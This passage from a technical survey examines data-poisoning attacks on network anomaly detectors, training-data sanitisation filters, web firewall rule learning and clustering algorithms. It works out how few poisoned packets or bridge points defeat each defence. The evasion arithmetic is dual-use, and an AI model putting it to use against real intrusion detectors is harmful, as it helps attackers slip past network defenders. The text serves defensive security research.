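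"Add more if bigger" also adds chaff in many intervals, but it puts most of the volume into the highest peaks, and the MAD doesn't depend on how high they are. An attacker who knew that the operator used ANTIDOTE could combine the two schemes by adding a fixed amount whenever the entry link was busier than its median. If a flow dominates its entry link and has a bell-shaped distribution with a spread of 10, adding 10 in this way would raise the scaled MAD to about 17. Adding 10 in intervals chosen by coin toss would raise it to only about 11. Nelson reports no test of this combination on ANTIDOTE, and his multi-week experiments used only "add more if bigger", which ANTIDOTE handles well.

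### Attacks designed for the robust detector

The globally informed attack, the strongest against plain PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. This result is weak evidence of robustness, because Nelson designed the attack to maximise variance, which PCA-GRID doesn't use. An attacker with the same knowledge would presumably maximise the MAD instead.

The choice of algorithm may also bias the results in the detector's favor. Nelson chose PCA-GRID over other robust methods of the same type because it resisted his poisoning attacks best, so it would probably do somewhat worse against other attacks.

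He left the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, but thought it unlikely that any poisoning could completely ruin a detector built on robust estimates. The MAD's 50% breakdown point supports this view only if the attacker alters fewer than half the rows. Coin-toss chaff already alters about half, and an attacker could send some chaff in every interval. Li and colleagues derived the strongest attack for an attacker who can alter every row, but their attack targets ordinary PCA.

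In 2019, Joseph and colleagues still described the robust detector as resilient to poisoning. The experiments justify that description for uneven chaff designed to inflate variance, but neither they nor the later studies of robust PCA in network monitoring establish it for an attacker who adapts to the MAD.

### Other robust detectors in network monitoring

Many of those studies use "robust PCA" to mean a different method, which splits the traffic table Y into two parts. A low-rank table L holds the regular patterns, and a sparse table S, consisting mostly of zeros, holds the anomalies. Abdelkefi, Jiang and Wang (2010), in *Robust Traffic Anomaly Detection with Principal Component Pursuit*, were among the first to apply it to network traffic. The algorithm minimises

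‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁

while keeping L + S equal or close to Y. The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which is small when a few patterns explain the traffic, and the second is λ times the total size of the entries in S. A larger λ makes it more expensive to treat something as an anomaly.

In *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018) tested robust PCA on 8,322 packets from a staged attack sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Plain PCA missed most of the attack packets. With the theoretically recommended λ of 0.011, robust PCA flagged many normal packets. They then chose the λ that best detected the first two stages of the attack, 0.157, and found that it also gave far fewer false alarms and missed attack packets on the third. However, they trained the model only on packets recorded before the attack began, so the training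 data was not poisoned. Choosing λ also required labelled attacks.

Chaff may be a difficult case for this method. The theorems that guarantee a correct split assume that anomalies are scattered evenly over the table, but chaff on one flow always lands on the same links. It also forms a regular pattern. Suppose an attacker adds c units to each of l links in n of a week's 2,016 intervals. On its own, this chaff adds c√(nl) to the objective the algorithm minimizes if it is placed in L, and λcnl if it is placed in S. With the theoretical value λ = 1/√2016, L adds less once nl exceeds 2,016. For a route of four links, the threshold is 504 intervals, or a quarter of the week. Coin-toss chaff occupies about half the week, so the algorithm would tend to count it as normal. This calculation leaves out the genuine traffic, and only an experiment could show how much that changes the result.

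*Study of Anomaly Detection Based on Randomized Subspace Methods in IP Networks* (Kaloorazi and de Lamare, 2017) tests robustness to measurement noise rather than to an attacker. Its detectors multiply the traffic table by a random matrix and build the subspace from the product, which avoids PCA's usual calculation. The tests used artificial traffic for 120 links, with random measurement noise and anomalies at randomly chosen places. At the higher noise level, the randomized detectors did better than plain PCA, and the low-rank method did poorly because the noise contaminated its table of anomalies. The random subspaces captured almost the same variances as PCA's, so chaff that shifts PCA's subspace would probably shift theirs too.

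In *An Application of Robust Principal Component Analysis Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Bağcı Genel and Çelik (2024) compare PCA-GRID with ROBPCA, which combines a similar search with a robust estimate of how the measurements vary together. They injected 100 anomalies of each size into one week of Abilene flows, one at a time, at random places. The table gives the share that each method detected.

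| Size of anomaly, relative to normal volume | PCA-GRID | ROBPCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 93% | 78% |
| 1.5 times | 93% | 78% |
| 2 times | 94% | 76% |
| 8 times | 70% | 86% |
| 10 times | 83% | 90% |
| 12 times | 91% | 98% |

PCA-GRID oddly caught more of the tiny anomalies than of most of the large ones, possibly because it flagged many intervals whether or not they contained an injection. Bağcı Genel and Çelik give no false positive rate, because measuring it would have required cleaning the data first, so we can't tell from the table which method is better. The results have even less bearing on poisoning, since a single random anomaly is very different from a week of chaff aimed at one flow.

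*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a study of newer detectors, similarly concludes that researchers had not yet carefully studied noise contamination in cybersecurity.

Theorists have considered deliberate corruption more directly. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) presents an algorithm that recovers a low-rank subspace despite both noise and malicious data, but uses it to predict a number rather than detect anomalies. Awasthi (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, developed a form of PCA for data in which an attacker may change every measurement slightly, including during training. That assumption fits chaff better than assuming most rows are clean, but the method guarantees only that the subspace is within a constant factor of the best possible. An operator would still need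 traffic experiments to find out how large a flood could pass undetected.

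## Experiments in filtering the training data

Sanitisation removes suspect items before the final model learns from them, whereas ANTIDOTE limits their influence. Suspect items are hard to identify without labels, and dropping whatever the current detector flagged hardly slowed the boiling-frog attack on PCA. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) instead had many small detectors vote on each item.

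### How the vote works

The method cuts the training traffic into consecutive slices, each a few hours long, and trains a separate detector, called a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then classifies every packet as normal or abnormal. The micro-model trained on Tuesday afternoon's traffic may label an attack from that afternoon as normal, but the others were trained on other traffic and should label it as abnormal.

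Let Lᵢ be 1 if micro-model i calls a packet abnormal and 0 if it calls it normal. The packet's score is the weighted share of abnormal votes:

score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N).

Simple voting gives every micro-model equal weight, while weighted voting sets wᵢ to the number of packets that micro-model i trained on. The filter keeps packets that score no higher than a voting threshold V. The final detector trains on these packets, and a separate model of abnormal traffic is built from the rejected ones.

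Suppose four micro-models are each trained on 1,000 packets during quiet hours, and a fifth is trained on 6,000 during a busy period. With V = 0.45, the filter would keep the packets whose scores are in bold.

| Packet | Simple voting | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| Home page request, seen in every slice | **0** | **0** |
| Harmless form, seen in two quiet slices | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Attack, seen in one quiet slice | 0.8 | 0.9 |
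| Attack, seen only in the busy slice | 0.8 | **0.4** |

Weighted voting did slightly better in the experiments, but as the last row shows, it rewards an attacker who strikes when traffic is heavy.

The method assumes that each attack appears in only a minority of the slices. Cretu and colleagues argue that this is usually true over long periods, because administrators patch or disconnect infected machines. They acknowledge exceptions, such as floods of traffic and very fast worms. If an attack appears in a share p of the slices and every micro-model trained on the other slices flags it, its score under simple voting is 1 − p. The filter therefore removes it only if p < 1 − V. With V = 0.35, the attack must appear in fewer than 65% of the slices to be removed.

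A lower V removes more persistent attacks, but it also removes more harmless traffic. Slice length involves a similar compromise. Short slices confine an attack to fewer micro-models, but a micro-model trained on too little traffic will classify ordinary packets as abnormal. Three-hour slices worked best in the tests.

### Tests on three university servers

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic, about four million packets, at three servers. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (2010), which Cretu published under her later surname, Ciocarlie, says the servers belonged to a university computer science department. The server www hosted the department's home page, www1 hosted the students' pages, and lists hosted the mailing lists. The researchers trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours of traffic and had them vote on the next 100 hours. The packets that passed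 the vote became the training data for the final detector, which was tested on the last 100 hours.

The experiments used the filter with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram stores every short string of bytes in its training data and flags a packet if too many of the packet's strings are new. Payl learns how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length and flags packets that depart too far from those frequencies. The main experiment tested accidental contamination, because the recorded traffic contained real attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums.

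| Detector and server | Attacks detected, unfiltered | Attacks detected, filtered | False positives, unfiltered | False positives, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

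Average detection across the six rows rose from 17% to 87%, which matches the fivefold improvement that Cretu and colleagues report. Much of the improvement comes from Anagram, which is unusually easy to contaminate. It treats a string as familiar after a single appearance, so one attack packet in the training data can make it miss every later copy.

The false positive rate rose in five of the six cases. *Data Sanitization*, an earlier paper on the method by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007), reports that filtering raised Anagram's false alarms on www1 from 544 to 776, in test data that contained 99 attack packets. On www, the rates in the table imply an increase from about 66 false alarms to more than 2,200. The exception was Payl on lists, where the unfiltered data had produced a misleading profile for packets of one particular length.

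Cretu and colleagues proposed checking alarms automatically by sending flagged packets to a shadow server, a copy of the web server with instruments that reveal whether a request is actually an attack. One set of these instruments made the server about 44 times slower. But if only 0.1% of harmless requests are flagged, the average delay rises by a factor of just 0.999 + 0.001 × 44, or 1.043. At Payl's false-alarm rate of 6.64%, the factor is 3.9, so the method is practical only for detectors that raise few false alarms.

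Cretu and colleagues chose the slice length and V that worked best against attacks they already knew about, so these results are close to the best the method could give on this traffic. The detection rates cover only the forum attacks, because nobody knew what else the traffic contained. In another test, they injected four worms, each into a small fraction of the slices, and the filtered detectors caught every copy.

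### An attack in every slice

To break the method's assumption, Cretu and colleagues planted one of the forum attacks in every slice and in the data used to train the final model. With Anagram and V = 0.35, detection fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. Detection probably stayed above zero because the test data also contained three other kinds of forum attack. The false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so the operator would not have noticed the poisoning from it.

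Such an attack can take very few packets. Anagram learns a string from a single copy, so under simple voting the attacker needs about one packet in each of 65 slices, plus one in the data for the final model. At www1's rate of traffic, the 100 slices would hold about 2.3 million packets, so the attacker's share would be around 0.003%. This is enough because the filter counts slices rather than packets. Cretu and colleagues expected long-lasting attacks to require considerable resources, such as many source addresses. That may be true of an attack on many sites at once, but poisoning a single server would take few resources.

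The poison has to repeat the same strings to work. Another test used 2,100 different samples from a program that scrambles attack code. Each slice got 20 of them, and the data for the final model got the other 100. Every micro-model still flagged all of those 100, because on average 82% of their strings were new to it. The filter removed them, and the final detector performed as well as it did without the poison.

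### Sharing models of abnormal traffic

If every slice of a site's training data contains the attack, the site can't find it by voting, but another site might. Cretu and colleagues therefore suggested that sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic. They limited the exchange to these models because normal traffic differs too much from site to site.

With Anagram, a site can delete from its normal model every string that also appears in a partner's abnormal model. This is fast, but attacks and harmless requests share many strings. A slower method is to remove the training packets that match a partner's abnormal model and then retrain. Cretu and colleagues poisoned one server at a time with each of the four forum attacks and used the other two servers as its partners. The table gives averages over the four attacks.

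| | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, poisoned | 45% | 52% | 48% |
| Attacks detected after either repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives, poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| False positives after deleting strings | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| False positives after retraining | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |

Deleting strings took less than half a minute per server, while retraining took between 11 and 33 minutes. On lists, deletion removed 15% of the strings in the normal model, compared with 0.4% for retraining. (Ciocarlie's thesis gives slightly different false positive rates for some of these cases, but the pattern is the same.)

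The experiment assumed that the two helping servers had received the same attack and filtered it out. That is reasonable for a worm that attacks everyone, but an attacker who wants only one server's detector to miss an attack has no reason to send the poisoned data anywhere else, so the helping servers would have no model of it. Cretu and colleagues hoped that some members of a large enough group would have seen any given attack, which is least likely when the attack is new and aimed at one site.

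Sharing also lets a hostile partner attack the other sites by putting ordinary requests into its abnormal model. Those sites would then delete the requests from their normal models and start flagging legitimate users. This would resemble the allergy attack on worm filters. Cretu and colleagues left this problem to future work and suggested that reputation systems might help.

### Calibration and updating without an operator

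An operator without labelled attacks can't tune V and the slice length as the researchers did. Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, set both from the traffic itself. A slice ends when the rate at which new strings appear levels off, which took about two hours and twenty minutes on average at both www1 and lists. To choose V, they set aside the packets that every micro-model accepts. If p(V) is the share of the remaining packets that a threshold of V would keep, they choose the V that maximises

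p(V) − V.

This rule favours a low threshold that still keeps most of the disputed packets. It set the threshold at 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. With both settings chosen automatically, Anagram detected 93% of attacks on www1 with 0.16% false positives, compared with 100% and 0.10% after manual tuning. On lists, automatic and manual tuning gave identical results.

An attacker could also try to influence V. Suppose 900 disputed packets score 0.1 and another 100 score 1, so the rule sets V to 0.1. If the attacker adds 700 harmless packets that half the micro-models reject, the rule sets V to 0.5. An attack then needs to appear in only half the slices to survive, rather than 90%.

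The self-updating version keeps the latest 25 micro-models, which cover about 75 hours, and replaces the oldest whenever it trains a new one. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues tested it on www1 with two sets of traffic recorded months apart. When the newer traffic began, alarms rose both with and without updating. The alarm rate then dropped below 1% with updating but stayed at about 7% without it.

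Updating also helps an attacker, as it did with the hypersphere detector. With V = 0.35 and simple voting, a new kind of request needs to appear in 17 of the 25 slices before the filter keeps it, which takes about 51 hours. Ciocarlie acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a slow attack from a legitimate change, but says the attacker would have to know or guess how fast the detector adapts. An attacker who keeps sending the same packet needs to know very little, although each copy may set off an alarm until the detector accepts it.

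### Filtering by trust

Information from outside the traffic model can help with filtering. Ciocarlie tried discarding requests that the web server had answered with an error page. This cut false alarms from 181 to 120 in about 85 hours of traffic, though she warned that a server may also report success when an attack has worked.

*WAPP* (2026), a study from the security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, takes this idea much further. Its program, also called WAPP, writes rules for a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. The program learns from live traffic what each form field normally contains, and the firewall blocks everything else.

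To find out when such learning becomes unsafe, the researchers turned off the filtering and trained WAPP on 990 harmless requests plus some poison. The field tested was the username box of a practice website with deliberate security flaws. They assumed the poison had already passed the existing firewall and that the server had accepted it.

| Poison in the training data | Attacks that the learned rule let through |
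|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% to 10% | 100% |

The study classes learning as "degraded" at 0.2% and "broken" at 0.5%, here about two and five poisoned requests. Even without poison, the detector missed 30% of attacks on a free-text comment field, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

WAPP's filter can discard requests that the existing firewall flagged or the server rejected. It can also require at least 50 observations, from at least 50 internet addresses, spread over at least 12 hours, and can limit how many requests count from any one address. The last rule allows a special character in a field only if that character appears in at least 90% of the values observed.

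The researchers tested all seven measures on separate artificial data for another application, with 1,080 harmless and 116 poisoned requests. Together, the measures cut the share of attacks let through from 35% to 9%, and the share of rules that admitted at least one attack from 73% to 11%. WAPP's resilience score, which combines these two figures, rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

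The researchers also calculated each measure's average contribution over all combinations. Of the 37-point gain, the character rule supplied about 15 points, and firewall flags and server responses about 10 each. The requirements for many addresses, many observations and a long period added only about one point each, and the limit per address added nothing. Measures based on trust in the source therefore helped little in this test, and an attacker with 60 addresses and more than 12 hours could satisfy those requirements. The character rule still stopped that attacker, whose chosen character never appeared in more than half the values. An attacker has to supply 90% of a field's requests to get a character admitted if legitimate users never type it.

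When the researchers applied WAPP's default filter to the poisoned username and comment fields, no attacks got through at any level of poisoning up to 10%. But the rules also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. The character rule excludes, for example, the comment "Great product, arrived on time!", because fewer than 90% of comments contain a comma or an exclamation mark.

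In another test, lowering the cutoff from 90% to 10% reduced the number of legitimate usernames blocked from 28 of 43 to zero, and the rule still stopped all 13 real attacks. At that setting, though, an attacker who sent a tenth of a field's requests could get a new character admitted. All these tests used controlled applications, so the rates may be quite different on a busy public site.

### Rare behaviour and common attacks

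The character rule and the micro-models both treat what is common as safe. A filter that learns this way from the data it is supposed to clean can itself be poisoned, because an attacker can make an attack common by repeating it. The filter will also discard some harmless behaviour just for being unusual, even when nobody attacks.

Suppose a university opens exam registration for 48 hours each term. In 300 hours of training traffic, the registration requests would appear in 16 of the 100 three-hour slices. If the micro-models trained on the other 84 slices flag the requests as abnormal, their score is 0.84, and a filter with V = 0.35 removes them. The final detector may then flag next term's registration requests. The operator could keep the requests by raising V to 0.84, but an attack that appeared in just 16 slices would then also stay in the training data.

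Cretu and colleagues deliberately discarded some rare traffic because they considered the random parts of cookies and submitted forms useless for describing a site. Removing such noise can make a model more precise. But they acknowledged in their 2007 paper that the filter also removes rare, legitimate events and may therefore increase false positives.

Ciocarlie suggests using the shadow server to check the filter itself, for instance by having the server examine a random sample of the training packets. She intended this check for an attacker who doesn't know the slice length and so sends poison as often as possible. Random sampling would rarely catch a careful attacker. If the server examined 0.1% of the packets, it would have only a 6% chance of seeing any of the 65 poisoned ones in the earlier example.

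To counter better-informed attackers, she suggests that the server check the packets on which the micro-models disagree. This could expose an attack present in 65 of 100 slices, because the other 35 micro-models would still flag it. An attacker could avoid the check by sending 35 more packets, one for each remaining slice, so that no micro-model flags the attack.

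## Simulated attacks on clustering algorithms

An attacker who poisons a clustering algorithm wants it to form the wrong groups. For example, merging two malware families could lead analysts to treat them as one.

Suppose single linkage, with a cutoff of 3, sorts six items on a line into {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. The clusters are 8 apart, so one added point can't join them, because it would leave a gap of at least 4 on one side. Two points at 4.7 and 7.3 leave gaps of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.7, so single linkage merges all eight items into one cluster. These bridge points lie well inside the range of the data, unlike the distant outlier that makes k-means merge two clusters.

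### Describing the attacker and measuring the damage

Biggio, Ariu and colleagues built a general framework around this idea in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), crediting the idea to a 2008 paper by Dutrisac and Skillicorn. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

Each simulated attack had one of two goals. In the first, termed poisoning and classed as an availability attack, the attacker tries to change the grouping of all the data as much as possible. In the second, an integrity attack termed obfuscation, the attacker disguises a few samples so that they join an existing cluster, and tries to leave everything else grouped as before.

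The attacker's knowledge may cover the data, the features that describe each item, the algorithm and its settings. In all of the experiments, the attacker is assumed to know all four. The attacker's capability is how many items they can add, or how far they can alter their own samples.

To measure the damage, Biggio and colleagues compare the clusterings before and after the attack, leaving out any added items:

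d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖.

Y has a row for each original item and a column for each cluster, with a 1 marking the item's cluster. Y′ is the same table after the attack. An entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two items share a cluster and 0 if they don't, so the subtraction leaves a 1 or −1 for every pair that the attack joined or separated. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the bridge puts nine more pairs of original items in the same cluster. Each pair appears twice in the resulting matrix, so d = √18, or about 4.2.

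### Searching for the best bridge

Trying every possible set of added points would take far too long, so Biggio and colleagues add one point at a time. When single linkage stops at k clusters, k − 1 more links would join them all. The attack considers one candidate point in the gap that each of these links would bridge, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing among the candidates.

"Best" reruns the clustering with each candidate point and keeps the one that does the most damage. It is slow and can fail to bridge wide gaps. In the example, a single point at 4.7 joins the lower cluster without changing how the original items are grouped, so Best has no basis for choosing it as the start of a bridge.

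"Hard" avoids the reruns by assuming that any candidate will join the clusters on either side of it. The estimated damage then depends only on the sizes of those two clusters. Joining clusters of 100 and 50 items changes 5,000 pairs, while joining clusters of 100 and 2 changes 200, so Hard tends to select gaps between large clusters.

"Soft" also avoids the reruns, but it replaces yes-or-no membership with probabilities. The probability that an item x belongs to a cluster is proportional to the sum of exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h) over the cluster's members xⱼ, where h sets how quickly a member's influence fades with distance. The estimated damage then changes smoothly, which can lead the attack to begin a bridge that needs several points.

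### How a bridge breaks up other clusters

In these tests, Biggio and colleagues reset the algorithm's cutoff after every added point to produce the clustering closest to the original one. A real program couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the original clustering for comparison, so the results show the least damage that the added points could cause.

Choosing a new cutoff can undo a merger but break up other clusters. Suppose the first example also contains a looser cluster, {20, 22.8, 25.6}. With the bridge in place, a cutoff of 3 wrongly joins nine pairs. Lowering it to 2.65 separates the first two clusters again but splits the loose cluster into three single items, even though the attacker placed no points near it. Only three pairs have then changed, so d is √6 instead of √18 and the algorithm chooses the lower cutoff.

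Biggio and colleagues ran each test five times. The artificial data formed banana-shaped clouds in two dimensions. The malware samples came from a collection made in March 2010. Six measurements described each sample's web traffic, including the number of requests and the average length of the requested addresses. The digits were 784-pixel images of 0, 1 and 6.

| | Artificial data | Malware | Digits |
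|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 80 | 475 | 990 |
| Original clusters | 4 | about 9 | 3 |
| Added items | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Added share of all items | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Pieces per original cluster, random points | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pieces per original cluster, Best | 2.4 | 1.5 | 33.9 |
| Pieces per original cluster, Hard | 3.8 | 2.4 | 34.0 |
| Pieces per original cluster, Soft | 3.9 | 2.8 | 33.9 |
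| Original clusters per final cluster, Soft | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

(The paper defines the last five rows as maximums, but values such as 1.02 are possible only if they are averages.)

The attack mainly split the malware clusters, turning about nine into 20 to 25. Most of the new clusters contained samples from only one original cluster, so an analyst would have more groups to inspect but would rarely find two families mixed together.

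When the attacker controlled only 0.2% of the digit data, or about two images, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 100, the most the test allowed. This is probably because images of the same digit are all roughly equally far from their neighbours, so lowering the cutoff slightly detaches many of them at once.

Random points had no effect on the malware or digit clusters because each one formed its own cluster, so the attacker needed knowledge of the data. Biggio and colleagues conclude that having many measurements per item protects clustering against random poisoning but makes it more vulnerable to well-placed points.

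### Hiding samples in an existing cluster

For the obfuscation test, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3, which formed a fourth cluster. The attacker wanted them to join the 6s, so the attack moved each 3 some distance in a straight line towards the nearest 6.

The 3s joined the 6s when each image could move a distance of about 3 to 4. Spread over 784 pixels, this is a typical change of 11% to 14% of the brightness range, and the altered images still looked like 3s. Larger changes worked less well because some of the altered 3s that had formed a bridge for the others moved closer to the 6s and left a gap behind them. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could alter only the few samples needed for a bridge, but they did not test this.

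### Why complete linkage needs another attack

Bridges don't work against complete linkage, because added points can't bring the farthest members of two clusters closer together. With a cutoff of 3, the points at 4.7 and 7.3 would form their own cluster.

An attacker can still change the order in which items merge. If the attacker adds points at 2.5 and 3.2, complete linkage first joins 2 and 2.5, then 0 and 1, and then adds 3.2 to {2, 2.5}. The original cluster {0, 1, 2} is now split between {0, 1} and {2, 2.5, 3.2}, which can't merge because their farthest members are 3.2 apart.

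In *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, Biggio and Roli (2014) devised an attack specifically for complete linkage. They report that it works on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Later experiments, described below, suggest that complete linkage withstands attacks designed for other algorithms much better than single linkage does.

### Moving one point in k-means

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2020) altered one existing item and looked for other items that changed clusters as a result, which they call spill-over samples.

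In k-means with two clusters, the boundary lies halfway between the centres. Suppose cluster A has ten items, including ones at 4.8 and 4.9, and its centre is at 0. Cluster B's centre is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker moves the item at 4.9 to 10, so it joins B without shifting B's centre. The nine items left in A now average −0.54, which moves the boundary to 4.73. The item at 4.8 is now on B's side, although the attacker did not move it.

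Chhabra and colleagues prove that such samples can exist, but an attack succeeds only if an item lies in the narrow strip that the boundary crosses. If A had 1,000 items, the same move would shift the boundary by only about 0.002. This small shift fits the earlier proofs that large, well-separated clusters are hard to disturb.

One attack on a pair of clusters picks the item in one cluster closest to the centre of the other. It then tries different alterations to that item, within a limit, and keeps the one that changes the clustering most. Researchers tested it on k-means and on Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that merges the pair of clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance of items from their cluster centres.

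| Data | Algorithm | Items in total | Items that changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 140 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 |
| Small images of 1 and 4 | Ward | 363 | 24 |
| Small images of 8 and 9 | Ward | 354 | 21 |
| Larger images of 1 and 4 | Ward | 400 | 11 |
| Larger images of 2 and 3 | Ward | 400 | 2 |

The counts include the altered item, so only one unaltered seed changed cluster. Ward's method was usually more sensitive, probably because an early merge can affect all later ones.

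Chhabra and colleagues also wanted the altered item to escape notice, so they required it to be closer to the clusters, relative to their spread, than at least a tenth of the data. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) found in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* that this test missed an obvious flaw in the images. Some altered pixels were brighter than the format allows, which a simple range check would have caught. When Cinà and colleagues cut those pixels back to the maximum, the attack still worked, but the number of changed items fell from 24 to 21 in one test and from 11 to 9 in another.

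### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Chhabra and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the clustering algorithm but can see its results. Cinà and colleagues make the same assumption in a more general attack, which alters many items at once. Their attacker has the whole data table and can submit altered versions to the algorithm to see the resulting groups.

The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and changes earlier attempts. It starts with a random table ε of changes to the chosen items. In each round it picks an earlier table, favouring successful ones, mixes it with the latest, and then alters or deletes a few entries at random. It submits the altered data and scores the result by

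φ + λ‖ε‖₀‖ε‖∞,

where a low score is good for the attacker. The first term, φ, is the similarity between the clusterings before and after. ‖ε‖₀ is the number of altered measurements, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest alteration, so the penalty favours small and sparse changes. To save queries, the attack only moves items towards the cluster that it wants them to join.

Cinà and colleagues measured the similarity between clusterings by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. With 110 queries per attack, AMI fell steadily as the changes grew for k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups items using a network of their similarities. On images of shirts and boots, k-means was more robust than spectral clustering. In some settings the attacker altered up to 60% of the boots, or 30% of all images, far more than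 most attackers could control.

On the larger images of the digits 2 and 3, the attack could alter about 30 pixels in a single image and make 12 images change cluster. Chhabra and colleagues' attack had altered 413 pixels to move two images.

Cinà and colleagues prove that their search almost certainly finds the best attack if it runs forever, but the proof gives no guarantee for a search of 110 queries. Their attacker also needs the victim's data. To relax this assumption, they designed the poison on one sample of 1,600 clothing images and tested it on another sample from the same source, where it still lowered clustering quality.

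### Density-based clustering

DBSCAN looks for crowded regions instead of centres. The user sets a radius and a number called MinPts. An item with at least MinPts items within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of each other share a cluster. DBSCAN treats isolated items as noise. Because clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour, an attacker can merge them by adding items between them, much as in single linkage.

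In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) attacked AnDarwin, a tool that looks for plagiarised Android apps. AnDarwin describes each app by a set of code features and uses DBSCAN to group similar apps. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one author has presumably copied another. Merging the clusters of two honest developers would therefore make both look suspicious. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because false accusations could lead the operator to abandon the tool.

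AnDarwin measures similarity by dividing the number of features that two apps share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose two apps have equally many features and none in common, and each bridge app replaces a share x of the first app's features with features from the second. Neighbouring apps on the bridge then have a similarity of (1 − x)/(1 + x), which must be at least the required similarity T. At the limit, the attacker needs

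(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

bridge apps. That is 2 for T = 0.5 and 8 for T = 0.8. The formula holds when MinPts is 2 or 3. With MinPts = 5, every bridge app needs more neighbours, so the attacker has to replace T with √T in the formula, and the number for T = 0.8 rises to 17. A few more apps may be needed at the ends of the bridge.

In a test on 1,394 apps in 273 clusters, Crussell and Kegelmeyer found that even a small number of mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. In supplementary material, they also checked for bridges that accidentally joined other clusters and found none. One index of agreement between clusterings was much more sensitive to the attack than AMI, so it is risky to compare studies that use different measures.

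HDBSCAN\* is a newer relative of DBSCAN that chooses a suitable density for each part of the data. Attacking it with a genetic search is slow because each attempt requires reclustering all the data. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by replacing HDBSCAN\* with FISHDBC, an approximate version that can update an existing clustering. It clusters the untouched items once, then updates the result with only the poisoned ones. On handwritten digits, Sonic was about 27 times faster than the full search with 1% of items poisoned and 8 to 10 times faster with 10%, and it did similar damage.

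Villani and colleagues then ran other algorithms on the poisoned data. The table shows the AMI between the clusterings before and after poisoning when the attack was designed against HDBSCAN\*.

| Algorithm | 1% of items, small changes | 10% of items, larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| DBSCAN\* (a variant of DBSCAN) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 |
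| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The paper labels both this set of results and a second set as coming from newsgroup messages on four topics, but according to its text, one of them comes from handwritten digits. This set is almost certainly the digit one, because the digit test had only two clusters, and merging them reduces AMI to 0. The attack on the messages targeted two of the four topics, and merging two of four equal clusters would leave an AMI of about 0.75.

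Complete linkage was much more resistant to this poison than single linkage. On the other set of results, with 10% of items altered, complete linkage scored 0.65 and single linkage scored 0.20. However, Sonic's search imitated only density-based algorithms and single linkage, so an attack designed for complete linkage might do more damage. The single-linkage scores are also hard to interpret. They stayed the same when the attacker altered ten times as many items, and Villani and colleagues report no test with random changes, which might also have disrupted such a fragile clustering.

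One research team describes its study as the first on how poisoning attacks transfer between clustering algorithms, but *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) had already analyzed attacks across clustering techniques.

### Comparing the attacks

| Study | Algorithm | Data added or altered | What the attacker knows | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Single linkage | 5% added (malware) | Data, features, algorithm and settings | About 9 clusters become 20 to 25 |
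| Chhabra and colleagues | k-means | 1 of 400 items altered (hand postures) | Data, clustering results and approximate distance measure | 5 items change cluster |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Ward | 1 of 363 items altered (small digits) | Same | 24 items change cluster |
| Cinà and colleagues | Ward | 1 of 400 items altered (larger digits) | Data and results of queries | 12 items change cluster |
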